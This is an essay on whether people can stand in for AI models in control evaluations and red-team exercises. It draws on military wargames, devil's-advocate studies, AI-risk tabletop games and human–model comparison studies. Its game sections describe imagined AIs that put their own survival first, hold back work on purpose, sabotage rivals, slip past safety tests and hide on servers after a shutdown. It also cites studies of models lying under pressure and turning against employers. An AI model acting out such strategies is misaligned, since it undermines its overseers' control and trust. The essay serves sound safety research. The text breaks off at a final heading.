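
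The organisers had practical reasons for much of this. Live exercises at nine places in the United States depended on the simulated war, and stopping it when Red won in the first week would have cut them short. But Buck Kernan, the general in charge of the command, had described the game as "free play" and said that Van Riper had the opportunity to win, according to the Spokesman-Review.

### What the wargame can show

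Millennium Challenge was one game with one Red commander, and no outside analysts attacked the same fleet for comparison. Van Riper was a senior officer with a large staff, and he might have thought of the same attack if someone had simply asked him how to sink the fleet.

Analysts had noticed part of the weakness from the outside. On 15 July, before play started, they concluded that Red's flights over water were consistent with training to hit an important American ship with missiles from several directions almost at once. But their assessment seems not to have led Blue to expect that Red would use this ability first, and soon. Van Riper decided to do so by reading Blue's threats as the man who had received them. This is the best evidence in the case for taking the role, and it concerns timing and motive rather than the discovery of a new kind of attack.

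The case is poor evidence about the strength of the attack, because the simulation unrealistically favored Red in some ways and Blue in others. A software flaw prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down any missile launched from the air. But when the naval officer removed every such hit from his count, Blue regained only one ship, a cruiser. Blue fired 117 missiles of one type, although the navy expected to own only fifty of them by 2008. Van Riper wrote that nobody should draw conclusions from Blue's success against Red's ballistic missiles.

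No one can check the exercise's realism either, because the war it simulated never took place. Nate Jones, who requested the report, says the exercise foreshadowed the challenges the United States would face in Iraq and in later conflicts. That is reasonable as a general warning about cheap weapons, but Iraqi forces did not sink an American fleet in 2003.

The game is much better evidence of how organisers can waste a role player. *Six Rules for Wargaming*, a War on the Rocks article by two people who took part in the event's red-teaming, calls it a "poster child" for how not to run a wargame. Resetting the fleet was defensible, because a team that has learned how it loses on the first day may still want to practise the second day. The mistake was treating what followed as a test. Van Riper found it hard to see how any scripted event could help assess the command's ideas.

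A dispute like the one about nerve gas could arise in any exercise with a persona. Van Riper had based his character on a description of the adversary prepared for the game, which he says clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded. The exercise director said that the general wouldn't do it. Either could have been right about the character, but the director was also running an event that a chemical attack would have made much harder to run. An engineer who built a safeguard could similarly dismiss an attack on it by saying that the model would never behave like that. Of the reasons in the table, "he wouldn't do it" is the easiest to abuse, because it is the only one that sounds like a judgement about the enemy. Three days after the first refusal, the controllers refused a second request to use the gas, this time saying that Blue's response would be too secret for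 the exercise.

### Evaluations of analytic techniques

American intelligence agencies teach role-taking as one of several "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and less biased. The agencies adopted these techniques widely after their mistaken reports of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found that none of the agencies they asked routinely measured whether the techniques worked.

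The few experiments found on intelligence analysis techniques gave mixed results. In a study from 2000, a structured way of testing hypotheses made analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in another. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation tested "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which an analyst lists every explanation and looks for evidence against each. It reduced the tendency to favour a first guess, but only among people who had never worked in intelligence. Philip Tetlock found in two experiments that writing scenarios made predictions less accurate, although intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare for several futures, not to pick one.

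Artner and colleagues then read 63 intelligence products, most of them from the CIA. Eighteen showed signs of a structured technique, usually alternative scenarios. These tended to cover a wider range of outcomes than the rest, which mostly assumed that current trends would continue. However, the analysts chose when to use a technique, and may have done so for questions that already had many plausible outcomes. The researchers did not check whether any of the predictions came true.

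Role-taking hardly appears in the sample. One document presented its scenarios from a foreign government's point of view, and the researchers thought this helped to anticipate that government's reactions. They could not tell whether the analysts had put themselves in the foreign leaders' place or had reports of what those leaders were considering. One doubtful case in 63 is too little to judge the technique by, but it suggests that analysts seldom use in print what their manuals teach. Some may have used role-taking in preparation without saying so.

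Later work is more critical of the techniques, but no more informative about playing a role. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared working analysts' probability estimates with and without the method of competing hypotheses. Analysts who used the method were no more accurate, and their estimates were less consistent with one another. So an agency's decision to teach a technique is weak evidence that it works. Red-cell manuals record what experienced people think is sensible, and nobody seems to have compared a cell's forecasts with those of ordinary analysts on the same questions.

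### Assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists have tested a role similar to the red cell, the devil's advocate, who is assigned to argue against a plan. The Catholic Church introduced the office in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends the method and suggests rotating the job, but it warns about advocates whom nobody takes seriously. The planners may then become more confident, because their plan appears to have passed a test.

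*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, compared appointed devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Groups discussed a problem with one or the other among them, and those with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. The appointed advocates came in three kinds: the group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that he disagreed with it, or didn't know what he thought. All three did worse than the sincere dissenter. Since this included advocates who believed their own case, being appointed seems to make dissent less effective even when the advocate isn't pretending.

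One reason, according to a companion study, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), is that people who listened to an appointed advocate tended to think up more arguments for what they already believed. The ministry describes this danger, and Artner and colleagues also cite academic studies in which a devil's advocate sometimes increased confidence in the favoured view.

*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. Nemeth found that a devil's advocate was less effective than a sincere opponent, but both results can be true because Schwenk's comparison was with no challenge at all.

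A tester who plays a hostile AI model is in one sense an appointed critic, because she doesn't share the model's goals. Nemeth's results suggest that this could weaken her effect on listeners. Developers may treat her attack as a performance and go back to defending their design. The results are much weaker evidence about whether she will find good attacks, because the experiments measured what the listeners thought of, not what the dissenter did. The *Red Team Handbook* claims that making analysts argue for a position they reject often makes them more aware of their own assumptions, but it gives no measurements.

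Van Riper did not share Red's goals either, but he sincerely wanted to win, and he thought that the command's ideas needed to face an enemy who could. A tester who doubts that the safeguards will hold can be sincere in the same way, whatever she thinks of the model's aims. A company could therefore choose players who have already said that the safeguards are weak, and let them keep playing until they succeed or change their minds. But someone who badly wants to win will choose the attack most likely to work, even if the model would be unlikely to choose it.

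Sincerity also matters less when the tester can carry out the attack. A devil's advocate can only argue, and listeners can discount his arguments if they doubt he means them. But if a tester gets a harmful change past a company's real safeguards in a trial, the log will record it whether or not she believed in her role.

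## Exercises in which people have played an AI

People who play an AI have far less precedent to draw on than a general playing the enemy, who has centuries of military history. The practice is still older than today's language models. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held private text conversations in which he played an AI confined to a computer and the other person had to keep it there. He published who had won but not what anyone said.

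Most exercises since then have been tabletop games about the near future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, designed the best-known one. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems help to build better AI systems and surpass humans by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes an afternoon he spent playing the AI in a game based on that scenario. About a dozen people took part. The players acting as the US President and his chief of staff sat opposite Adler, and one man on his left played the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and Adler's character grew more capable as the game went on.

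Kokotajlo had run an earlier version at a conference in Berkeley in November 2024, with two groups playing separately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who played the head of OpenAI in one of them, recounts it in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*. The researcher Jan Kulveit played the AIs.

Three other games differ in who plays the AI. In The Treacherous Turn, the players together control a single misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want from it (Kokotajlo, *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*, 2023). The Endgame, which D. Scott Phoenix tried out in Berkeley in 2026, divided about forty people into teams, one of which played the AI. A game designer who took part describes it in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*. In Intelligence Rising, the players run the governments and companies racing to build advanced AI, and nobody plays the AI itself. It is useful here because it has been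 run so often. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games.

| Exercise | Who played the AI | Source of its goals | Opponents | Who decided what worked | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 games and their forerunners | Usually one player | Dice, or a draw from a range | Players as governments, companies and others | Facilitator | Some players' own accounts |
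| The Treacherous Turn | All the players together | The scenario | Humans run by the game master | Game master, with dice | Rules and a starter scenario |
| The Endgame | A team of three | Unclear | Teams for companies, states, investors and the public | Game master | A participant's account |
| Intelligence Rising | Nobody | None needed | Rival states and companies | Facilitator, with dice | The facilitators' paper |

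### Letting chance choose the goals

Adler rolled dice to decide what his AI character wanted. The character was not evil, but if it had to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. This is a more interesting part than an ordinary villain because such an AI has no reason to do harm until its survival is at stake, and the player has to watch for that moment.

In Mowshowitz's game, the die roll went the other way, giving the AIs goals close to what was truly good. The game ended well, which *AI 92 Behind the Curve* attributes to the roll. Mowshowitz thinks that in reality the AIs would have been far more likely to be misaligned, and that the same story would then have ended badly.

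Drawing the AI's goals at random stops players from choosing whichever motive they find easiest to act. If the player keeps the result secret, the other players also have to work out what the AI wants. In one of the AI 2027 games, the Western countries' AI was aligned, meaning that its goals were the ones people would want it to have. Whenever the other players tried to get more work out of it, it announced that it was deliberately holding back, which horrified them and led them to assume that it was misaligned. After the game, the player explained that the AI had been trying to arrange a smooth transition. An exercise that always makes the AI hostile, as a control evaluation does, can't show how often people would mistake a well-meaning system for a dangerous one.

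In another game, the player drew the AI's goals from a range that included aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. The resulting AI strongly wanted power but kept to some ethical limits. It also wanted to follow its developer's specification for how it should behave, for which the players used OpenAI's real Model Spec. Under the spec, the AI had to obey its operator's standing instructions in most matters, so when people inside an AI company began fighting for control, it mattered who was at the computers writing those instructions.

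One participant reported that the American companies' safety tests missed the problem with this AI because they mostly looked for flagrant misconduct, which it would never have engaged in. Few people asked to play a rogue AI would have invented one with scruples, so the draw probably led the group to a weakness they would otherwise have overlooked. But the tests were imaginary, and the people at the table decided what the companies would look for and what they would find.

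The same participant had played an earlier game in which a worried and capable American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. This time China had the worried and capable government, and the AI won easily. The participant attributed this to China having less computing power and influence with which to push for a pause. That may well be right, but the group played each version only once, and the AI's goals may have changed along with the governments.

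The designers also decide which goals go on the list and how likely each one is. If five faces of the die stand for an aligned AI, games will tend to end better than if only one does, and neither result is evidence about real AI systems. Rolling a die is also a slow way to cover the list. With six equally likely goals, it takes 14.7 games on average for each to come up at least once (6 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕ + ⅙)). An organiser with time for only four games would learn more by choosing four different goals in advance and telling only the AI's player which one is in use.

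The dice determine the AI's goals but not its beliefs about the people watching it. Adler could have had his survival-minded AI cooperate or commit sabotage, depending on whether he thought it expected to get caught.

Another difficulty is deciding how many AIs to include. After the game with the scrupulous AI, a reader objected that real systems get many of their goals from the instructions each customer gives them, so there should be thousands or millions of AIs with different aims instead of a handful. Someone involved in the game replied that it had allowed for this, but that the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90 per cent of the computing power. A control evaluation usually concerns one company's model, so it avoids most of this problem, although copies of that model could still receive conflicting instructions.

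### What the players say they learned

Adler writes that the role gave him an interesting view of what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, though he admits that a real superintelligence would probably have better plans. Mowshowitz, who thinks the AIs are the hardest role to play, learned most about people, whose temptation to trust the AIs and hope for the best was even stronger than he had realised. The AIs only had to seem helpful and didn't need to manipulate anyone, because any company or government that refused to hand decisions over to them expected to lose to one that agreed.

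Mowshowitz learned this while playing a chief executive under pressure from rivals, the kind of situation where role play did well in the forecasting experiments. His experience doesn't show that someone playing the AI would find anything new.

People playing AIs have made some surprising choices. In one game, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build more powerful successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. In another, an American AI stopped helping to improve AI until people it trusted were in charge of the company, but was willing to sabotage the Chinese programme in the meantime. An outside analyst, who thinks of the AI as the threat, can easily forget that a stronger AI would be a threat to it, but someone who has just spent two hours playing the AI is less likely to.

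Yet people can reach the first of these ideas without playing a game. When a writer suggested it online, some replies said that it had already happened in a game. There were also objections that a misaligned AI might build its successor anyway, because it feared a rival company's AI would do so first, or that it might be able to solve the control problem its makers could not, and so have less reason to refuse.

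None of the exercises had a second group analyse the same scenario from outside, so nobody can work out how many of the players' ideas an analyst would have missed, or how many of an analyst's ideas the players missed. Players in the AI 2027 games may have missed some strategies. When a reader suggested several that the characters in the scenario could have used, one of the AI 2027 team replied that none of them had come up in the games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

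Players' impressions of how much they learned are hard to interpret. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* thought they had learned about as much from The Endgame, which took an hour and a half, as from one of Kokotajlo's games, which took more than six hours. Short games may be efficient, but people can also feel that they have understood more than they have, as in the experiments with couples.

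### Fun, fatigue and familiar stories

Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI* describes an evening party game at a 2026 conference on AI control in which a reporter played a double-dealing AI. She found that the points system tempted her to cheat and that many players gave up as they got tired.

Tabletop games have a related problem, because players come to enjoy themselves. The Treacherous Turn was designed to be fun because its makers thought nobody would learn much from it otherwise. That is sensible for a game, but it encourages players to choose dramatic plans. If Ruth's finance department made a game of its expenses policy, the colleague playing Martin would probably forge a hotel bill. Hardly anyone would add four miles to each journey, as the real Martin does. Players have even less reason to wait quietly when they must cover several months in half an hour.

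Players may also take their plans from stories about AI. In The Treacherous Turn's starter scenario, an AI built to play games finds itself in a new game that awards points for expressions of human happiness. Writers on AI safety have used goals like this in thought experiments for years, so players who have read their work know roughly what is supposed to go wrong. In the AI 2027 games, the players start from a published story. If five groups that have read the same material come up with the same plan, their agreement is weak evidence that a real AI would choose it.

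The Treacherous Turn has one advantage as a research tool. Several people share the part of the AI, so they have to explain their plans to one another, whereas a single player can keep most of the reasoning private. The game also comes with a web tool in which players write down their schemes and track the AI's upgrades. A researcher could compare those notes with a list of threats drawn up by analysts, but nobody appears to have done so.

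### Who decides what works

Because the systems attacked in these games don't exist, somebody has to decide whether an attack would have worked. The Endgame relied heavily on its game master for this. It didn't track money or computing power, so a team could release a new model or launch a cyberattack just by declaring that it had, unless the game master objected. Some players were unsure whether the AI team represented a thinking machine or criminals who had got hold of a powerful model. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* recommends limiting what each team can do by giving it resources to spend, and having the AI's players begin as near-spectators who gain abilities as the companies build better models.

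The commenter who had played both games wished they could trust either one to respond accurately to creative strategies. In both, the outcome had seemed to depend on what the game master had time to decide on the spot. This is a particular problem for finding new attacks, because the game master has to guess quickly how an attack they haven't considered before would turn out.

Sometimes the players decide the outcome themselves. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game among well-known AI thinkers and former government officials in which the AI openly went rogue and the humans responded by unplugging all the servers, internationally. This took them a few months, by which time a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players counted the game as a loss because they largely agreed afterwards that such an AI would probably find some way to regain power.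 The game showed that a shutdown could take months to arrange. The players may also have been right that the AI would regain power, but nobody had played those moves, so they based the loss on what they already believed about superintelligence.

Games about past events would be easier to check, as the forecasting experiments were. A player of the AI 2027 games has suggested rerunning historical episodes to see whether a game plays out reasonably. Since no AI has taken over a country, this would test the human roles and the judging more than the AI's part. Kokotajlo's 2024 games were set in 2026, so someone could also now compare their moves with real events, if anyone kept a full list.

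### Forty-three games and seventeen forms

Intelligence Rising comes closest to a systematic record. Its three senior facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most games had eight to twelve players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI or were training to. There were four teams, usually two countries and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose their actions without knowing one another's choices, and the facilitator then worked out the results.

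Repeated games can show that an outcome is rare, which a single game can't. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in 43 games no team delayed releasing its most powerful AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many of the players knew about the dangers. If teams delayed in 7 per cent of games, the chance of seeing at least one delay in 43 games would be 96 per cent (1 − 0.93⁴³ ≈ 0.96). The teams behaved much like the company boards in the Panalba role plays, but teams in Intelligence Rising also had victory conditions and could lose by waiting.

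The weakness is in how the facilitators recorded the games. An optional form asked for an account of the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, but they filled it in for only 17 of the 43 games. They wrote reports for clients on about a quarter. For the paper, each facilitator reread his own records and listed what he remembered as important, and the three then sorted their lists into groups. People remember striking events better than they remember how often those events happened. If only the 17 documented games are counted, the chance of catching an event that occurs in 7 per cent of games falls to 71 per cent.

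Most of the paper's findings therefore use words like "often" and "usually" instead of numbers. For example, the facilitators write that pausing development at an earlier stage frequently led to better outcomes. They don't report how many games included a pause or how the other games ended, so readers can't judge how much difference pausing made. The three facilitators also acknowledge that they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

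They had designed the game as well. They built it so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so their observation that companies outpaced governments in most games partly reflects the rules. They also made technology advance faster than they expected, to shake players' assumptions, although real progress turned out to be closer to the game than to their forecasts. The same caution applies to any exercise in which the person who decides what an AI can do has a view about what AIs will do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out these biases themselves and ask other teams to run similar games and compare the results.

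Their remarks on acting are probably the most useful for anyone planning to play a model. The players, who came mostly from Europe and North America, were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, but the facilitators could not tell whether the more confident performances were also more accurate. Even American players had trouble switching between presidents of different parties, though they had watched both kinds for years. Most people have much less preparation than that for playing an AI.

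## How well a human stands in for a model

Armstrong advised casting role players who resemble the people they represent, and nobody closely resembles a language model. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to put people and models in the same position and see how often they choose differently. They have done so mostly in wargames, where both can work from the same briefing and list of options. The researchers usually wanted to learn whether a model could replace the human players, but their results also give some idea of how much the two differ.

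### People and models in the same crisis

The largest comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now very old. In its wargame, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the American president during a stand-off with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models received the same material. In each game, one model wrote the conversation of an imaginary team of six and gave the team's decisions. Each set-up ran for 80 games.

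GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o, the newest of the three, on 9, so the more capable models did not match the experts more closely. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose to use the AI weapon for targeting more often.

The models also responded to instructions in ways a human player would be unlikely to copy. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. Describing everyone on the team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change any model's decisions. A person playing an aggressive sociopath would probably make that trait the centre of the performance. Lamparth and colleagues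 also describe a "farcical harmony" among the simulated players, who hardly ever disagreed even when the instructions called for discussion.

However, Lamparth and colleagues had told the models to imitate teams of people, so the study measured how well they could do so. A model deciding for itself might have differed from the experts by more or by less.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of students at American universities. Three of the four simulations were about international tensions and one was about a wildfire. In each round, a group made three choices for its country or organisation, with three to six options for each. The models agreed with the students on 25 to 54 per cent of the choices in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Choosing at random would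 give 17 to 33 per cent agreement, so the second-round results were little better than chance.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex. A simpler explanation is that the published prompt asked for both rounds in a single answer. The students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas the models seem to have chosen without seeing any results. The prompt also cast each model as a think-tank analyst deciding for all the governments at once, which is closer to outside analysis than to playing a role. That may be why the models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and seldom reasoned about how to beat an adversary.

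The models were far less accommodating when each had a rival. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, a model announced an intention and separately chose an action, so it could bluff, and the models did. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none made a concession or withdrew. Deadlines changed their play a lot. Against its rivals, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one, while Claude won all its games without a deadline and only a third of the others.

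No people took part in Payne's games, and a critical reply in War on the Rocks argues that the findings are better evidence of how models behave in games than of how humans behave in crises. That makes them useful to someone who has to play a model. But the studies by Payne and by Solopova and colleagues would lead a tester to play the same model very differently. OpenAI's 5.2 model gave some of the most cooperative explanations in one study and never offered a concession in the other, so a tester who had read only one would be confident but wrong about how the model behaves in the other setting.

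Even in one setting, a model may not give a single answer that a human could copy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording or rerunning a crisis prompt changed models' decisions. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found that models playing rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma used human rules of thumb, such as changing strategy in response to the last result, but applied them more rigidly than people do and adapted less when the game changed. A human standing in for a model might therefore guess its rule correctly but abandon it sooner than the model would.

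Models have become much better strategists since 2024. The models in Payne's study reasoned about what their opponents believed, while the simulated players in Lamparth and colleagues' study mostly stated a preferred option. There is no sign that models have become more like people, but the studies used different games and measures, and none of the newer ones had close to 48 expert teams.

### A language model as Russia

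Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, describes a wargame in which a model played a human adversary, the reverse of a human playing a model. George Mason University's National Security Institute held it in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0, which acted as Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort, and the two sides made moves over five turns. The institute's prompt weighted various Russian institutions, the Putin regime most heavily. It also set a penalty for escalation, calculated from the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home.

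When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coastguard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made the inspection look like aggression. In response, some of the attachés wanted to press on, while others urged restraint. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the model's behaviour coherent and its tendency to use deniable pressure realistic.

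But the experts also found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, never had one head of state approach another privately, and never overreacted. When it played Russia, there were none of the bottlenecks, corruption or garbled reports that the experts expected of the real country.

Wolfe blames the prompt for much of this. The escalation penalty rewarded caution, and the prompt gave Putin the most weight without describing how he makes decisions. Wolfe also suspects that language models tend towards reasoned consensus because of the text they learn from. A single game with a single prompt can't show whether the prompt or the training text mattered more.

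When ChatGPT played Russia, it filled gaps in its prompt with a tidy bureaucracy. A person playing an AI model has the reverse problem, because she will fill gaps in her brief with her own human reactions. Even a brief that lists the model's tools and permissions can leave such gaps, just as one that lists Russia's ministries can. Scoring can also distort her play. If she loses points whenever a safeguard catches her, she may play as cautiously as ChatGPT did, and observers may mistake that caution for how the model would behave.

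The attachés and experts could at least recognise what was missing, because they had spent years studying Russia. Few people know a newly built model that well, so an inaccurate portrayal could easily go unnoticed. But testers can often check the portrayal against the real model, which nobody could do with the Kremlin.

### Predicting what a model can do

People have repeatedly underestimated models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a large forecasting tournament expected too little progress on three tests of AI ability. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other subjects, underestimated progress by more than the other participants. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters when a model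 would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median forecast was after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, they found that models had already done it.

In an experiment from April 2024, people made the opposite mistake. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a game in which three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect each other to be perfectly rational all choose 0. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. They chose lower numbers against the models because many of them expected the models to reason better than people, but both models chose 50.

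In this game, overestimating the models did not hurt the students, but underestimating them could have. Against two opponents who choose 50, even a student who chose 0 would win, because the average would be 33 and the target 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A student who chose 29 would have lost if the models had been perfectly rational.

Mistakes also come from assuming that a model's abilities go together as a person's do. Someone who can solve hard equations can usually add up a restaurant bill. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people judging what else a model would get right after seeing it get a question right or wrong. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to trust them with, because the models' strengths did not follow the pattern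 people expected.

Predicting particular answers is harder still. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them how GPT-4 would answer a related question. They were right 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They did well when the second question was nearly the same as the first, but were right only 36 per cent of the time when it overturned an assumption, for instance by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. Reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer raised overall accuracy to 63 per cent and confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. With 700 predictions in each condition, the gain in accuracy could easily be chance.

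### Whether models predict themselves better

If people are poor at predicting a model, one alternative is to ask the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using twelve models and nine sets of tests for behaviours such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model did these things in various situations, then compared several ways of predicting which situations would make the behaviour more common. They scored each method by correlation, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 a useless one.

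| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
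| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage over asking it about AI agents in general, but the word "you" reliably made the answers more flattering. Given a description of the situation, models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below that of a generic agent. Another model, reading the record as an outside analyst, did better than the model reading its own. If a model gains nothing by speaking for itself, a human speaking for it has little reason to expect insight from the first person. She would probably do better to study the model's record, or the records of similar models.

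Watching a model is also an imperfect way to predict its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar ran the models through new scenarios generated from the same descriptions, and the results predicted behaviour in the original tests rather poorly (a correlation of 0.14). The correlation was higher, at 0.56, for a set of tests in which an AI agent could turn against the organisation it worked for. Of the nine sets, this one is the closest to a control evaluation, so watching a model may work best in the kind of test red teams need it for.

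Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had 18 models answer a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain the answer. Other models then predicted what each would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

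(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the explanation has provided 9 of the 30 points of possible improvement, or 30 per cent. The models' explanations provided 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement, and they helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not intervening, but it swerved into the men when the two groups changed places.

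These two results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues asked models to explain an answer they had just given and tested the explanation on a very similar case, while Blandfort and Pawar asked models about their general tendencies. A red team can therefore learn something by asking a model why it did a particular thing, but not much by asking how it tends to behave.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Critics replied that models are good at predicting anything similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. If the critics are right, a closely related model would be a good stand-in, but a person would be a poor one. People may find models easier to predict as the models become more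 capable. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), more capable models behave more coherently across settings, so an observer needs to know less about each setting.

### Abilities, knowledge, situation and motives

Suppose Ruth's company hands its expense claims to an AI agent, and she plays the agent instead of Martin the salesman. She could underestimate or overestimate its abilities. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The same month, the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its staff on any task drawn from its own work, partly because they relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out key findings. Ruth would never think of reading nine years of old claims before filing one, because it would take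 her a month. She might also play the agent with her own judgment about which results matter, which it may lack.

The agent has also read far more law and accountancy than the player has, but it knows nothing about her office beyond what is in its files and messages. It may also get details wrong with complete confidence. In the NATO wargame, the model offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia does not export to Poland, and based a safety zone on a treaty that doesn't provide for one. The player can look up the law, and organisers can keep office gossip from her if she doesn't already know it, but she will find it much harder to make a convincing mistake that she would never make herself.

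A model's situation may be the hardest thing for a human player to reproduce. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning in 329 turns, three times the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Several NATO attachés said the speed of the model's replies kept them under constant pressure, and no human player could have sustained that speed.

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If one copy in a thousand would make a certain choice, ten thousand copies will make it about ten times, but ten sessions with an equally unpredictable human player would have about a 1 per cent chance of showing it even once. A human player also remembers what they claimed in earlier sessions, while an agent that starts each conversation afresh does not, unless somebody gives it notes. A long-term plan that comes naturally to the player may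 therefore be impossible for the agent.

Stories about AI are most likely to mislead Ruth about a model's motives. OpenAI in November 2026 and Apollo Research in October 2026 reported conduct or reasoning that seemed to come from a model's ethical doubts, or from goals it thought its developers wanted. Someone playing a power-hungry AI could easily miss both motives. A model with ethical doubts might just do a poor job on work it disapproved of, and Ruth would not count that as an attack because she is looking for ways to steal from the company.

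### The strongest attack and the likeliest

The usual reply is that none of this matters much, because a test of safeguards needs the strongest attack, not the most likely one. This is a good reason not to worry about whether Ruth has captured the agent's personality, as long as she only takes steps the agent could also take.

That reply does not address differences in ability, however. If Ruth fails, the company learns only that the office can stop someone like Ruth. Even after twenty failed attempts, the success rate for people of her skill could be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14), and the result puts no limit on the success rate of an agent that is better than she is at the relevant task. A worst-case test therefore needs a player at least as able as the model, and such players are harder to find each year.

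Evaluators have to choose which harmful goals to test before anyone can look for the worst case. The strongest way to steal money and the strongest way to let work quietly go wrong are different attacks, and a safeguard can stop one while missing the other. A realistic idea of a model's motives helps evaluators notice goals they would otherwise leave out.

Preparing for the worst also uses resources, unlike choosing a low number in the students' game. Suppose Ruth can add only one new check. A forged hotel bill would cost the company £2,000, but she puts the chance of one this year at 1 in 200. Padded mileage would cost £240, and she puts its chance at 60 per cent. The expected losses are £10 and £144, so she should check the mileage. But if a single successful fraud would ruin the company, she should guard against it even if it is unlikely. People who worry about catastrophic harm from AI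 usually have that kind of loss in mind.

### When the model should play the part

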